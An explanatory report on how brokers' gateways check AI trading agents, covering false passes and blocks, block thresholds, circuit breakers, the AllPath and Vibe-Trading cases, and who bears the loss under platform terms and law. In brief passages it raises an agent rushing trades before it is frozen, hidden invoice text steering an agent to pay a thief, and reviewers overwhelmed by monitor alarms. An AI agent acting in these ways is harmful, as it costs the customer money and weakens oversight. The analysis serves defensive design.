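Failing open keeps customers trading, but it removes the checks when they may matter most. Heavy trading can overload a checking service, and trading is often heavy because prices are moving sharply. An attacker might also overload the service deliberately to get a bad order through. For the customer's rebalance, failing closed is clearly better, because a short delay does her little harm.

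The choice is harder when she wants to sell in a falling market, because failing closed could trap her. The broker can reduce this risk without letting unchecked orders through:

- Cancellations should work even when other checks are down. Coinbase follows a similar principle, in that a spend limit never blocks a cancellation.
- The exchange or broker can hold a stop-loss order that the gateway approved earlier, so it doesn't need a new check.
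- The customer's own trading screen can use a separate route that doesn't depend on the agent gateway.

A simple backup checker is another option. It might check only her order limit and her two permitted funds, which would be enough to reject a $60,000 sale or a purchase of mining shares. But it would pass the reversed rebalance, so the broker might use it only for orders under $500.

An outage can also prevent an agent from confirming whether an earlier request went through. If a payment request times out, Coinbase tells agents to retry with the same identifying key, because a new key can create another hold on the customer's money. For trades, a gateway should discard the requests that piled up during the outage, because they may include several copies of the same order, all based on old holdings and prices.

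### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

Stock markets have their own automatic freezes, called market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large move. Critics argue that these can make a fall worse. If traders expect a halt, they may sell while they still can, which pushes the market towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China tried a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index from the previous close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 pm and the 7% trigger at 1:33 pm, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it hit the triggers at 9:42 and 9:58 am, with only about a minute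 of trading between the two halts.

Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the Chinese regulator as saying that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had outweighed its positive effect. Analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. It adds that the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders also put pressure on the market that week.

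Jian and colleagues used second-by-second data from the Chinese futures market to look for a magnet effect. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders wanted to trade more while the supply of offers did not grow. Further price falls did not become more likely, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In a comparison period without a breaker, jumps were not linked to distance from the trigger. This is reasonable evidence that some traders rushed, though it comes from very few days when traders were already nervous.

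In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market in which volatility and trading both rise sharply as a halt nears, which makes the halt more likely. They report that their data support this.

The evidence from the US is mixed. A 2004 study by Goldstein and Kavajecz, cited by Jian and colleagues, found signs of a magnet effect on the New York Stock Exchange during the turbulence of October 1997. US market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and research on those halts is more favourable. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The WFE represents exchanges, which operate such halts, so it is not neutral. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic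 Them?* also concludes that the 2020 halts helped, especially by encouraging purchases of the worst-hit stocks, although it found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed.

So a halt doesn't always cause a rush, and the design of the trigger probably matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a mathematical model in which a trigger based on volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one based on a price level.

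Most of this doesn't apply to freezing one retail agent. Other traders don't know about the customer's $95,000 threshold, and her $6,000 orders are too small to move a large fund's price. The market also stays open while her agent is frozen. That is worse for her in one way, because prices can keep falling before the agent can act again, but she can still trade by hand.

If her own agent has information that it will lose its right to trade at $95,000, it might still rush to complete its planned trades when the account falls to $95,200. There is no evidence here that AI agents do this, but a gateway could reduce the risk by lowering its order limit as the account approaches the threshold. If she restarts her agent just after a market-wide halt, wider price gaps could make its trades more expensive, so she may do better to wait.

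The lessons from market-wide halts would matter more if millions of customers used the same 5% stop. After the market fall in the example, the customer's account holds about 58% in stocks, and an active agent would buy roughly $1,700 more in stocks to restore her target. Freezing many such agents at once would remove buyers from a falling market. Stops that also sold the customers' holdings would be worse, because they would add to the selling.

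## What goes wrong when intent is misjudged

A gateway that misjudges an agent's intent can let through an action the customer didn't want (a false pass) or stop one she did want (a false block). It can also suspend an agent that was working properly (a mistaken freeze). Even when the gateway correctly finds that an order fits the mandate, the mandate may not be what she wants. The table gives one trade for each case, again for the customer with $100,000.

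| Error | The trade | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | The agent sells $6,000 of bonds and buys $6,000 of stocks, the reverse of what she asked | She holds $12,000 more in stocks than she wanted, so a 10% fall costs her an extra $1,200 |
| False block | The agent tries to sell 200 shares of a falling stock fund, and the price check refuses | $200 for every further dollar the price falls |
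| Mistaken freeze | The exchange reports her sale of 120 shares twice. The gateway counts 240 sold and freezes the agent before it can buy the bonds | $6,000 sits in cash until she restarts the agent |
| Correct verdict on the wrong instruction | After a fall in stocks, the agent buys $6,000 of the stock fund to restore 60/40. She needs the money for a house deposit next month but hasn't changed her mandate | Another 10% fall takes $600 from the deposit |

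A customer learns of a block or freeze immediately, but when the gateway wrongly approves a trade, the customer sees only an ordinary trade confirmation. A broker that judges its gateway by complaints will therefore hear mostly about blocks, and may loosen checks that were working.

Many false blocks happen because the gateway doesn't check the place where the customer gave permission. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 false alarms from a check on AI agents in simulated tasks that included banking and airline bookings. In 15, the user had authorised the recipient only in ordinary text, and the check's list of approved recipients did not draw on that text. A customer who types "pay my sister back the $200" would have the same problem if her sister wasn't on the list. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. For example, one airline's rules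 did not cover bags already on a booking when a passenger moved from business class to economy.

A gateway can also block an order because of a change that doesn't matter. Suppose it approves the sale of 120 shares when the customer owns 1,320, and a reinvested dividend then adds two more. If the final check requires exactly 1,320 shares, it will refuse a sale that is still correct. The gateway could instead recalculate the portfolio, which would show that the sale still leaves the customer with 60.04% in stocks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses paired scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an agent's action from changes that don't. It cites earlier work in which monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

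A check that misses many suspicious requests may still help. In the simulated exchange of Li and colleagues, the judge let most suspicious requests continue, but in the rising market GoldenWhale's portfolio score grew by 8.5% and 5.2% in the two runs with the judge, compared with 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without it. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the judge, and four runs are too few to do so. Better verdicts would not have stopped agents from reacting to announcements of blocked sales. The two MOON promoters announced sales that the judge had blocked, and HappyTrader then sold about half its own tokens, citing those sales.

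### A protective sale that the gateway refuses

Suppose the customer has just rebalanced and holds 1,200 shares of the stock fund at $50, plus $40,000 of bonds. She has told her agent to sell 200 shares if the fund drops below $49. Bad news arrives overnight and the fund opens at $48 without trading at any price in between, which traders call a gap.

The agent sends an order to sell 200 shares for $9,600, which is within its user's order limit. But the gateway still uses yesterday's price of $50 as its reference, so her 0.5% tolerance sets the price floor at $49.75. Nobody will pay that much, and the gateway blocks any sale for less, so the agent tries again every half hour.

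| Time | Market price | What 200 shares would bring | Loss from the refusal | Value of her account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | $48 | $9,600 | $0 | $97,600 |
| 10:00 | $47 | $9,400 | $200 | $96,400 |
| 10:30 | $46 | $9,200 | $400 | $95,200 |
| 11:00 | $45 | $9,000 | $600 | $94,000 |

Shortly before 11:00 the account drops below $95,000, and her 5% stop freezes the agent. Correcting the reference price now won't help, because the agent can't sell at any price. If the first order had gone through, the stop would still have tripped that morning, at a share price of about $45.40 instead of $45.83, but the agent would already have finished the sale she had asked for.

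The day's outcome doesn't settle whether the check was right, because the refusal would have saved her $400 if the fund had recovered to $50 by noon. The problem is that the check measured the wrong thing. She set the 0.5% limit to stop her agent from selling below the market price, which was $48 at 9:30.

Basing the floor on the price when the agent decided to sell would prevent the first refusal. The floor would then be $47.76, and the order could go through at $48. But if the price fell to $47 in the few minutes the order took to reach the market, the new floor would block it too. For a protective sale, the gateway could let the floor follow the current market price, as long as two independent price feeds agree. The gateway would also need a lower limit, perhaps $45, below which it asks the customer. Without that limit, someone who pushed down the price of a thinly traded asset could lower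 the floor too.

### Letting closing orders through

Limits on order value can also keep her from selling quickly. If she told the agent to sell all 1,200 shares at $48, her limits would spread the $57,600 sale over about two days.

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent whose gate never uses an order's value as a reason to block it if the order closes an option position. Such orders count only towards a daily limit on the number of trades. Zhang argues that closing a position reduces risk, and that a gate which can trap its operator in a position "is itself a hazard". Coinbase's exemption for closing positions follows the same idea.

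Under this rule, an agent that believes a false news story could sell the customer's whole stock fund in one order. If the fund then rose 5% before she noticed, she would miss a $2,880 gain. A large sale can also get a very low price in a thin market, so the exemption should cover only the value caps and leave the price check in place.

Closing a position doesn't always reduce risk, either. Suppose she owns a put option, which pays out if the stock fund falls. Selling the option closes a position but leaves her shares unprotected. A gateway that applies this rule has to check the whole account, not only the holding being reduced.

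The exemption also doesn't guarantee that a close will happen. A missing piece of software once stopped AllPath from closing option positions for two and a half hours after it had sold the related shares. AllPath logged 18 failed attempts before the orders went through.

The rule is especially useful when a position can expire, because waiting can then be very expensive. For the customer with two funds, a compromise would be to lift the caps only for sales she approved in advance, such as "sell if the fund drops below $49", and keep them for sales the agent decides on itself.

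### Why most stops can be wrong

Unwanted actions are probably rare, so even a good check can stop more legitimate requests than unwanted ones. In a hypothetical example, agents send a broker 100,000 requests, of which 100 are unwanted. If the check catches 95% of the unwanted requests and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it stops 95 unwanted requests and 999 legitimate ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
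|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wanted | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 requests the check stops, or 8.7%, are unwanted. The check stops a small share of wanted requests, but there are 999 wanted requests for every unwanted one.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through the same problem for computer security. Axelsson imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary records, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, it can wrongly flag only about one ordinary record in 100,000. Axelsson assumed these rates instead of measuring them, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

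He concludes that the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, and the same is true of the broker's check. If the check caught all 100 unwanted requests, the share of stops that are correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it wrongly stopped 0.1% of wanted requests instead of 1%, the share would rise to about 49%.

The harm from the 999 wrong stops depends partly on who deals with them. A customer whose agent sends ten requests a month would see one about every ten months, which seems bearable, but she would also learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong. Axelsson cites studies suggesting that most people who run power stations and factories would stop trusting an alarm well before nine in ten of its warnings were false.

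If the broker's own staff review the stopped requests, 1,094 reviews at five minutes each take 91 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that tired reviewers begin to approve everything, so a system that refers more cases to people can be less safe than one that refers fewer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that overloaded staff approve half of the unwanted requests they review. They then stop about 48 of the 95. A less sensitive check might catch only 80 unwanted requests but wrongly stop only 100 wanted ones, leaving staff with 180 requests to review. If the lighter load lets them reject 90% of the unwanted requests, they stop 72.

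### When a block is worth its cost

Whether to act on an alarm that is right 8.7% of the time depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an action is unwanted, C the cost of blocking a wanted action, and L the loss from allowing an unwanted one.

1. Blocking does harm only if the customer wanted the action, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. Passing does harm only if she didn't want it, so its expected cost is p × L.
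3. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × L > (1 − p) × C.
4. Solving for p gives p > C/(C + L).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general method, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this formula to security alerts. Suppose a false pass would cost the customer $6,000. If a false block costs her $60 because it only delays a routine order, the gateway should block when p is above about 1%. If it costs her $1,500 because the order would have protected her in a crash, the threshold is 20%.

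An alarm that is right 8.7% of the time falls between the two thresholds, so it justifies stopping the routine order but not the protective one. In total, the 95 correct stops save $570,000, at $6,000 each. The 999 wrong stops cost about $60,000 if the orders are routine, at $60 each, but almost $1.5 million if they are protective, at $1,500 each.

L can be smaller than the order. A $6,000 payment to a thief may be gone for good, but the customer can undo a reversed rebalance the next day. If the extra $12,000 in stocks falls by 5% before she notices, she loses $600. With C at $60, that loss puts the threshold at 9.1%, slightly above the alarm's 8.7%. The gateway should therefore block a suspicious payment on this alarm alone, but pass a suspicious rebalance of the same size unless another check provides a better reason to object. The rule that measures distance from her 60/40 target provides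 one without needing a probability.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly different threshold for banks. It assumes that investigating a suspicious transfer and contacting the customer costs the same whether or not the transfer is fraudulent. The threshold is then that cost divided by the amount transferred. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and an investigation costs €10. Letting the transfer through costs €100 on average, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. This threshold suits a phone call, which the bank pays for either way. Delaying a protective sale causes a loss only if the customer wanted the sale, so C/(C + L) fits that case better.

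A broker that also earns money from honest orders may need a fuller model. *FraudFox* (2026) warns against simply multiplying an order's value by its probability of fraud. Its method also counts the profit on honest orders and the costs of investigations and false alarms.

The formula works only if p is a real probability, as Höppner and colleagues note. When an LLM judge reports a confidence of 0.2 that an order is unwanted, the number means little unless about 20 of every 100 such orders turn out to be unwanted. A broker could check this by asking customers about past orders. With the invented figures above, a random sample of 1,000 passed orders would most likely include no unwanted ones, so the broker would do better to sample orders that scored close to the threshold.

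C is also hard to estimate. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. For the refused sale, a broker might count the $600 the customer lost on the morning the price fell to $45, but not the $400 the refusal would have saved her on a morning when the price recovered. That would make false blocks look more expensive than they are.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* also recommends escalating very uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold. This is sensible in computer security, where an analyst can often investigate an alert while work continues. But an escalated trade has to wait, so escalating a protective sale can cause the loss the customer was trying to avoid.

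### AllPath's seven and a half weeks

AllPath, the personal trading agent with the exemption for closing options, also provided a small field test of misjudged intent. Zhang's October 2026 report covers a single operator, who was also the paper's first author. The main account was for paper trading, using live market prices but no real money. A second account mirrored the operator's real holdings, but the software never sent orders from it.

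Each night, an AI model reviewed the day and proposed changes to the agent's written trading strategies, such as the price at which to sell. Code then accepted a proposal only if it applied to the same strategy file the agent had worked from, raised the file's version number, and did not change whether the strategy was active or could trade without approval.

For the first two and a half weeks, from 11 to 27 August, the operator also had to approve every nightly proposal. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two that had passed every code check. In both vetoed cases, the agent had planned to buy a stock on a dip, but the stock rose, and the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator thought chip stocks moved in cycles and preferred to wait for the next fall. The proposals did not mention that belief, and none of the code checks could have applied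 it.

For the next five weeks, until 2 October, nightly proposals took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. The agent made 56 revisions this way, and the checks rejected none. Each took effect within about two minutes. When the operator had to approve revisions, the median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was more than three days.

The lack of rejections is weak evidence that the revisions were good, because the code checked whether a change was well formed, not whether it was wise. The operator's later actions are more informative. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added by itself, typically after eight days. For instance, the agent added an exit rule to four strategies at once on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, but if some of these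 revisions were false passes, they stayed in force for about a week.

AllPath also had a case of a correct verdict on a wrong instruction. One strategy was supposed to stop buying a stock once it reached a certain share of the account, such as 12%. The rule was "below 12", but the system recorded shares as decimals, so 12% was 0.12. Every holding was therefore below 12, and the limit could never stop a purchase. The agent's nightly review found the mistake, and the operator approved the correction.

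In another failure, no check ran because the operator's four live strategies sat in draft status for days and the software monitored only active ones. Their stop-loss rules were off, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator eventually noticed, and AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on such strategies. In a separate incident, the broker's system sent replies without order numbers, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. This used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never happened. The operator found the problem by reading the journal.

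A single deployment like this is limited evidence. The operator explained the vetoes from memory, had no money at stake, and might have decided differently with real savings in the account. The two periods came one after the other in different markets, so comparing them can't establish whether manual approval was safer. Only 12 orders went through the approval queue. Zhang claims only that these events happened. The case shows that an agent's proposal can pass every check and still be unwanted, but not how often a retail broker should expect this.

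### What Vibe-Trading's 250 passed tests leave out

Developers can test a gateway's code much more thoroughly than its judgement. In *Vibe-Trading*, Wu, Li and Huang (2026) present software that checks each order a trading agent proposes against a mandate covering permitted instruments, order size, exposure, borrowing, daily activity and an expiry date. They ran 250 tests of the system's boundaries in November 2026, and it passed all of them.

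Only 74 of the 250 tests concerned the order gate. Most of the others checked whether the software's reports drew on the right evidence and records. The order tests used a simulated broker with the network switched off, and they included a permitted case and a forbidden case for each boundary. For example, an order within the mandate had to reach the test broker, but an order sent after the user had withdrawn permission must not reach it. Counting the orders that arrived is a good method because it doesn't rely on the software's own records of its actions.

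These results are decent evidence that the gate enforces a mandate as written. They aren't evidence that the mandate matches what a customer wants, because each test uses the mandate to decide the right answer. Under the mandate with swapped targets, for instance, a perfect gate would pass every order that moves the portfolio towards 40% stocks, and the test would count those orders as successes. Developers also write tests only for the mistakes they think of.

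Wu and colleagues list vague goals as an open problem. Their example is a user who wants to "earn 2% from the stock market today". The agent has to choose a method, estimate its chance of success and tell the user what could go wrong. A mandate can limit how much the agent stakes on the attempt, but it can't show whether the user would have accepted that much risk for 2%.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a report can pass its checks and still be wrong. In four trials, an AI model made financial calculations and reported the results. All the numbers were correct, but both reports on option prices described a daily figure as an annual one. In another trial, the system wrongly blocked a harmless answer by declining to confirm results it had calculated and saved correctly.

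To test whether its boundaries match what customers want, a broker would have to ask them. It could show customers some decoded orders, including a few reversed ones, ask which ones they want, and compare their answers with the gateway's verdicts. It would need to ask before the trades, because a customer who has seen the price fall may decide she never wanted the purchase.

### Freezes that an outsider provokes

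Outsiders who can influence what triggers a freeze can stop a customer's agent without stealing a credential. They might do this to harm her, or because they would profit if her agent stopped trading. She may lose nothing directly, but the freeze leaves her portfolio unattended at a time they chose.

A freeze that only the customer can lift may also last a long time. The operator of AllPath, who was interested enough in trading to build an agent for it, took a median of 8.8 hours to answer a proposal. A customer with a job and no particular interest in trading could easily take longer.

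Repeated needless freezes can also lead customers to ignore warnings. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to test an alarm during a building's normal hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A customer who has restarted her agent after five needless freezes will probably restart it after a sixth without reading the notice, even though the sixth could be justified.

The best remedy is to freeze an agent only for things it has done itself, such as sending 50 nearly identical orders under its own credential. Failed logins by strangers or unexpected deposits are reasons to warn the customer, but they aren't evidence about her agent. If an outsider misleads the agent into misbehaving, a freeze is still correct, and the notice should tell her what the agent had been reading so that she doesn't restart it on the same misleading text.

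Milder responses also give an outsider less to gain. Gong suggests asking a person about new counterparties and unusual amounts, and pausing an agent's authority only for severe anomalies. AllPath has a related safeguard against losses: if the account falls too far below its peak, the agent's revisions need the operator's approval again, but the system keeps running. A broker could do the same with orders, letting the customer approve a sale on her phone without first deciding whether to trust the agent again. AllPath's safeguard was never triggered during the five weeks, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

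### Many agents frozen at once

A single mistake by the broker can freeze thousands of agents. Suppose a faulty price feed shows the stock fund at $45 instead of $50 for ten seconds. Every account split 60/40 appears to have lost 6%, which trips 10,000 customers' 5% stops. The agents stay frozen after the price is corrected, until their owners restart them. If each freeze interrupts a rebalance between the sale and the purchase, the customers are left with a total of $60 million in cash that they meant to reinvest.

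A broker that sees a wave of freezes should first check its own data and rules, as it would with a wave of rejections. But the cause may also be an AI model that many of the agents share. If the model is at fault, perhaps after an update, the freezes may be correct, and the broker should keep those agents frozen while it contacts the developer.

The broker should lift the freezes itself if its own data was wrong. Letting only the customer restart her agent protects her when the agent may be faulty, but it makes little sense when the broker can show that the loss never happened. The broker should still notify her.

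Restarting all the agents at the same moment could push up the fund's price, because thousands of them might place the same buy order at once. The broker could restart them in random groups of a few hundred, starting with those whose trades are half finished, and check the price between groups.

Preventing the freezes would have been cheaper than dealing with them afterwards. Requiring two price feeds to agree before a loss could trigger a stop would have avoided all 10,000 freezes in this example. The broker would respond more slowly, though, if one feed failed during a real crash. It could shorten that delay by having agents ask for approval while the feeds disagree, which would keep them from trading freely on a price that might be wrong.

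## Who bears the loss when a check fails

Suppose the gateway passes the reversed rebalance, and stocks fall by 5% before the customer notices. The mistake costs her $600. An AI company's model misread her instruction and her broker's gateway let the orders through, but she probably bears the whole loss under the terms she accepted.

### What the platforms' terms say

In August 2026, Finder compared the public disclosures of five companies that offer AI trading to retail customers. All five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

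| Platform | Who answers for a mistake | What helps the customer limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades | A separate account and a notification of each trade |
| Public | The customer alone must check the instructions and judge whether a strategy suits her | She approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | She sets the rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
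| Coinbase | The customer takes full responsibility for her trading | A separate sub-account and caps on capital and trade size |
| Webull | The customer alone must verify orders and monitor positions | The disclosures describe no separate sub-account, so the agent works in her main one |

Robinhood, Coinbase and Webull understandably don't want to answer for agents that other companies built, but Public disclaims the mistakes of an AI tool it supplies itself. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer types her instructions, the tool translates them into confirmation screens, and she confirms. The resulting agent then trades, without warning her first, until she or Public stops it. Nobody can reverse a completed transaction, and if one looks wrong, she is responsible for acting immediately to limit the loss.

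The agreement excludes all damages related to "Content", which includes the tool's interpretation of what she typed. It caps most other liability at what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which is zero if she paid nothing. She also has to cover Public's costs if her use of the tool leads to a claim against it. If the tool swapped her targets to 40% stocks and 60% bonds and she confirmed without noticing, the agreement would treat the result as her own decision.

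Robinhood offers slightly more. It says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute. It doesn't promise a refund, and its announcement doesn't explain how the team would see an instruction the customer typed into another company's app. By creating the account, the customer also authorises outside agents to trade for her, which makes it harder to argue later that a trade was unauthorised.

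Other companies' terms are similar. The broker tastytrade makes customers responsible for all orders, including those from unattended trading. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, says in its *Agent Platform Terms of Use* that an agent is solely a tool of a person who remains fully responsible for it.

Coinbase also sells AI advice through a registered investment adviser, which has a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in its clients' interest. A client who received careless advice could invoke that duty. But in a client summary on the SEC's website, Coinbase says it only gives advice and that clients are solely responsible for making the recommended trades.

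A broker can't use its contract to escape Rule 15c3-5, because US securities law voids any clause that waives compliance with that law, though the rule offers little protection for a $6,000 order. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, argues that Robinhood's disclaimers leave open whether an agent gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is its developer, the platform or someone else. An adviser would owe the customer duties that a software supplier does not.

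The customer may also risk more than the money in her account. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's wording suggests that the user is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. But some offences, such as spoofing, require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI model decides by itself to place and cancel an order.

### Why investor-protection insurance does not pay

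Robinhood's brokerage companies belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a US non-profit that protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. Finder says it doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

After the reversed rebalance, the customer owns 1,440 shares of the stock fund instead of 1,200. If her broker went bankrupt and the shares were missing, SIPC would work to restore the 1,440 shares she held, even though she had wanted 1,200. If the broker stays in business, SIPC has no role, because nothing is missing. Cryptocurrency customers may not have even this protection. Robinhood states that SIPC does not protect cryptocurrency held with its crypto company.

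### Unauthorised and unintended transactions

Payment law protects people well against unauthorised transactions, but much less against those they authorised and didn't want. In the US, Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits a customer's loss to $50 if she reports a stolen card or login within two business days. The limit applies only if someone moved her money without authority. If she gave another person her card or login and that person exceeded her instructions, she is liable in full for any transfers made before she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission.

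That rule was not written for AI agents, and a court might treat an agent as the customer's tool rather than another person. That probably wouldn't help the customer, because a payment she made with her own tool would count as her own payment.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must normally refund a payment that the payer didn't consent to. A record showing that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. If she did consent, the refund rule doesn't apply, even if she misunderstood what she was agreeing to.

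| What happened | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her password and pays himself | Unauthorised, so the bank normally bears most or all of the loss |
| Her agent pays the right shop for the wrong item, within her limits | Authorised but unintended, so she usually bears it |
| Her agent exceeds a spending limit that the bank was supposed to enforce | Unclear |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes her agent pay a thief | Unclear, though UK fraud rules may help |

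*Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing on UK rules by the law firm Freshfields, treats who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit as one of the central unanswered questions. The customer can argue that she consented only to payments within the limit. Her bank can answer that she gave the agent access, but that argument is weak if the bank promised to enforce the limit.

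For payments that involve fraud, Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The sender's payment provider must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and the sender's and recipient's providers split the cost equally. These rules protect people even though they authorised the payment, but they cover only fraud, so they would not cover a loss caused by an agent misreading an instruction.

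A valid mandate is good evidence of consent, so it can count against the customer. If she approved the draft with the swapped targets, her fingerprint would help the bank or broker show that she authorised what followed. If she signed a mandate for 60/40 and the agent does the reverse, the mandate helps her prove the mistake. She may still not get her money back, because most platforms' terms make her responsible for an agent's mistakes as well as her own.

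UK and EU rules also generally require two independent proofs of identity for an electronic payment, such as a PIN and a phone. An agent can't supply a proof such as a fingerprint, so Freshfields suggests giving it a short-lived token confirming that the customer supplied the proofs earlier. In a dispute, the token would be another piece of evidence that the customer gave permission.

These payment laws mostly don't cover the rebalance itself. Regulation E, for instance, excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If the agent sends $6,000 to the wrong bank account, the customer can at least argue under payment law that she didn't authorise the transfer, but if it buys $6,000 of the wrong fund, she has to rely on her contract and securities law.

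Under UK data protection law, when a firm makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person can generally expect the firm to tell her and can ask for a human to review it. This could matter if a bank's gateway froze a customer's account and the bank rejected her appeal automatically. The right is less useful against a bad trade, since her own agent chose it, not the bank. A review also can't undo a completed sale, and the right doesn't by itself entitle her to compensation.

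### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express plans to accept part of the loss. In April 2026, American Express announced a set of specifications for developers, the Agentic Commerce Experiences kit, together with a promise to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The two belong together, because the kit creates the record that decides whether a customer has a claim:

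1. The developer registers the agent with American Express, and the customer links her card to it.
2. The customer approves a structured record of what she wants to buy, and the agent sends it to American Express.
3. The agent receives a payment token that stands in for her card number.
4. The agent makes the purchase, and may send details of what is in the shopping cart.
5. If she disputes the charge, American Express can compare the purchase with the record.

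American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives the conditions for a claim:

- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered and must use the kit.
- American Express must have received the intent the customer approved.
- The purchase must differ from that intent.
- She must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where that is possible.

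An eligible customer would get back the full amount and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. American Express can reject a claim if it is fraudulent or if the instruction used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice".

The cover excludes subjective instructions, which is a serious limit. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the cover with a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. American Express could well decide that "quiet" is subjective, so this may be a poor example. Booking a $300 room would be a much clearer error, but a good gateway could have blocked it with an ordinary price limit. The cover therefore works best for mistakes that fixed rules could catch, and customers may have to bear the loss from mistakes that take judgement to detect.

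American Express described the cover as something for "the future", said full terms would follow, and reserved the right to change them. Its published specifications dealt with linking accounts, recording intent and issuing payment credentials, but agent registration, a condition of any claim, was still in development. So there is no record yet of how many claims it accepts.

A broker could adapt this model for instructions as precise as 60/40. The reversed rebalance would qualify as an error, while a disappointing response to "reduce my risk" probably would not. But a mistaken trade, unlike most mistaken purchases, can make money. If stocks rose by 5%, the customer would gain $600 and have no reason to report the mistake. A broker that refunded only reported mistakes would pay for the losses while customers kept the gains. It could reduce this problem by requiring claims within a day, or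 by automatically correcting every reversed order it found, including profitable ones.

### JPMorgan, FINRA and Congress

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, thinks customers who give outside agents access to their accounts should accept the consequences. "There's a liability transfer," he said on an earnings call on 13 October 2026, according to Bill Pan of The Epoch Times. For a US bank account, his claim fits the rule on people who share their login. It is less persuasive if the bank's own gateway failed to enforce a limit, and his remark doesn't determine who is legally liable. JPMorgan, like Schwab, also restricts which outside agents can access its systems.

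Steve Randich, chief information officer of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokers, said at an October conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) says the SEC takes the same position on firms that use generative AI to advise retail investors.

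Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the risks FINRA identified in January, including agents that exceed a user's authority and decisions that are too complicated to reconstruct afterwards. FINRA drew mainly on how its member firms use agents themselves. A broker must supervise its own agents, but how far it must supervise a customer's agent is less clear. If a broker breaches its supervisory duties, any fine goes to the regulator, so the customer would need a restitution order or a successful claim of her own to recover her loss.

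The AI developer may not owe the customer the duties that a registered broker does. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns that unregistered providers of automated trading aren't subject to the same oversight as registered ones, including rules that require them to put the client's interest first. If a general-purpose AI company doesn't have to register, its customers could be trading on unregulated advice even when they use a regulated broker.

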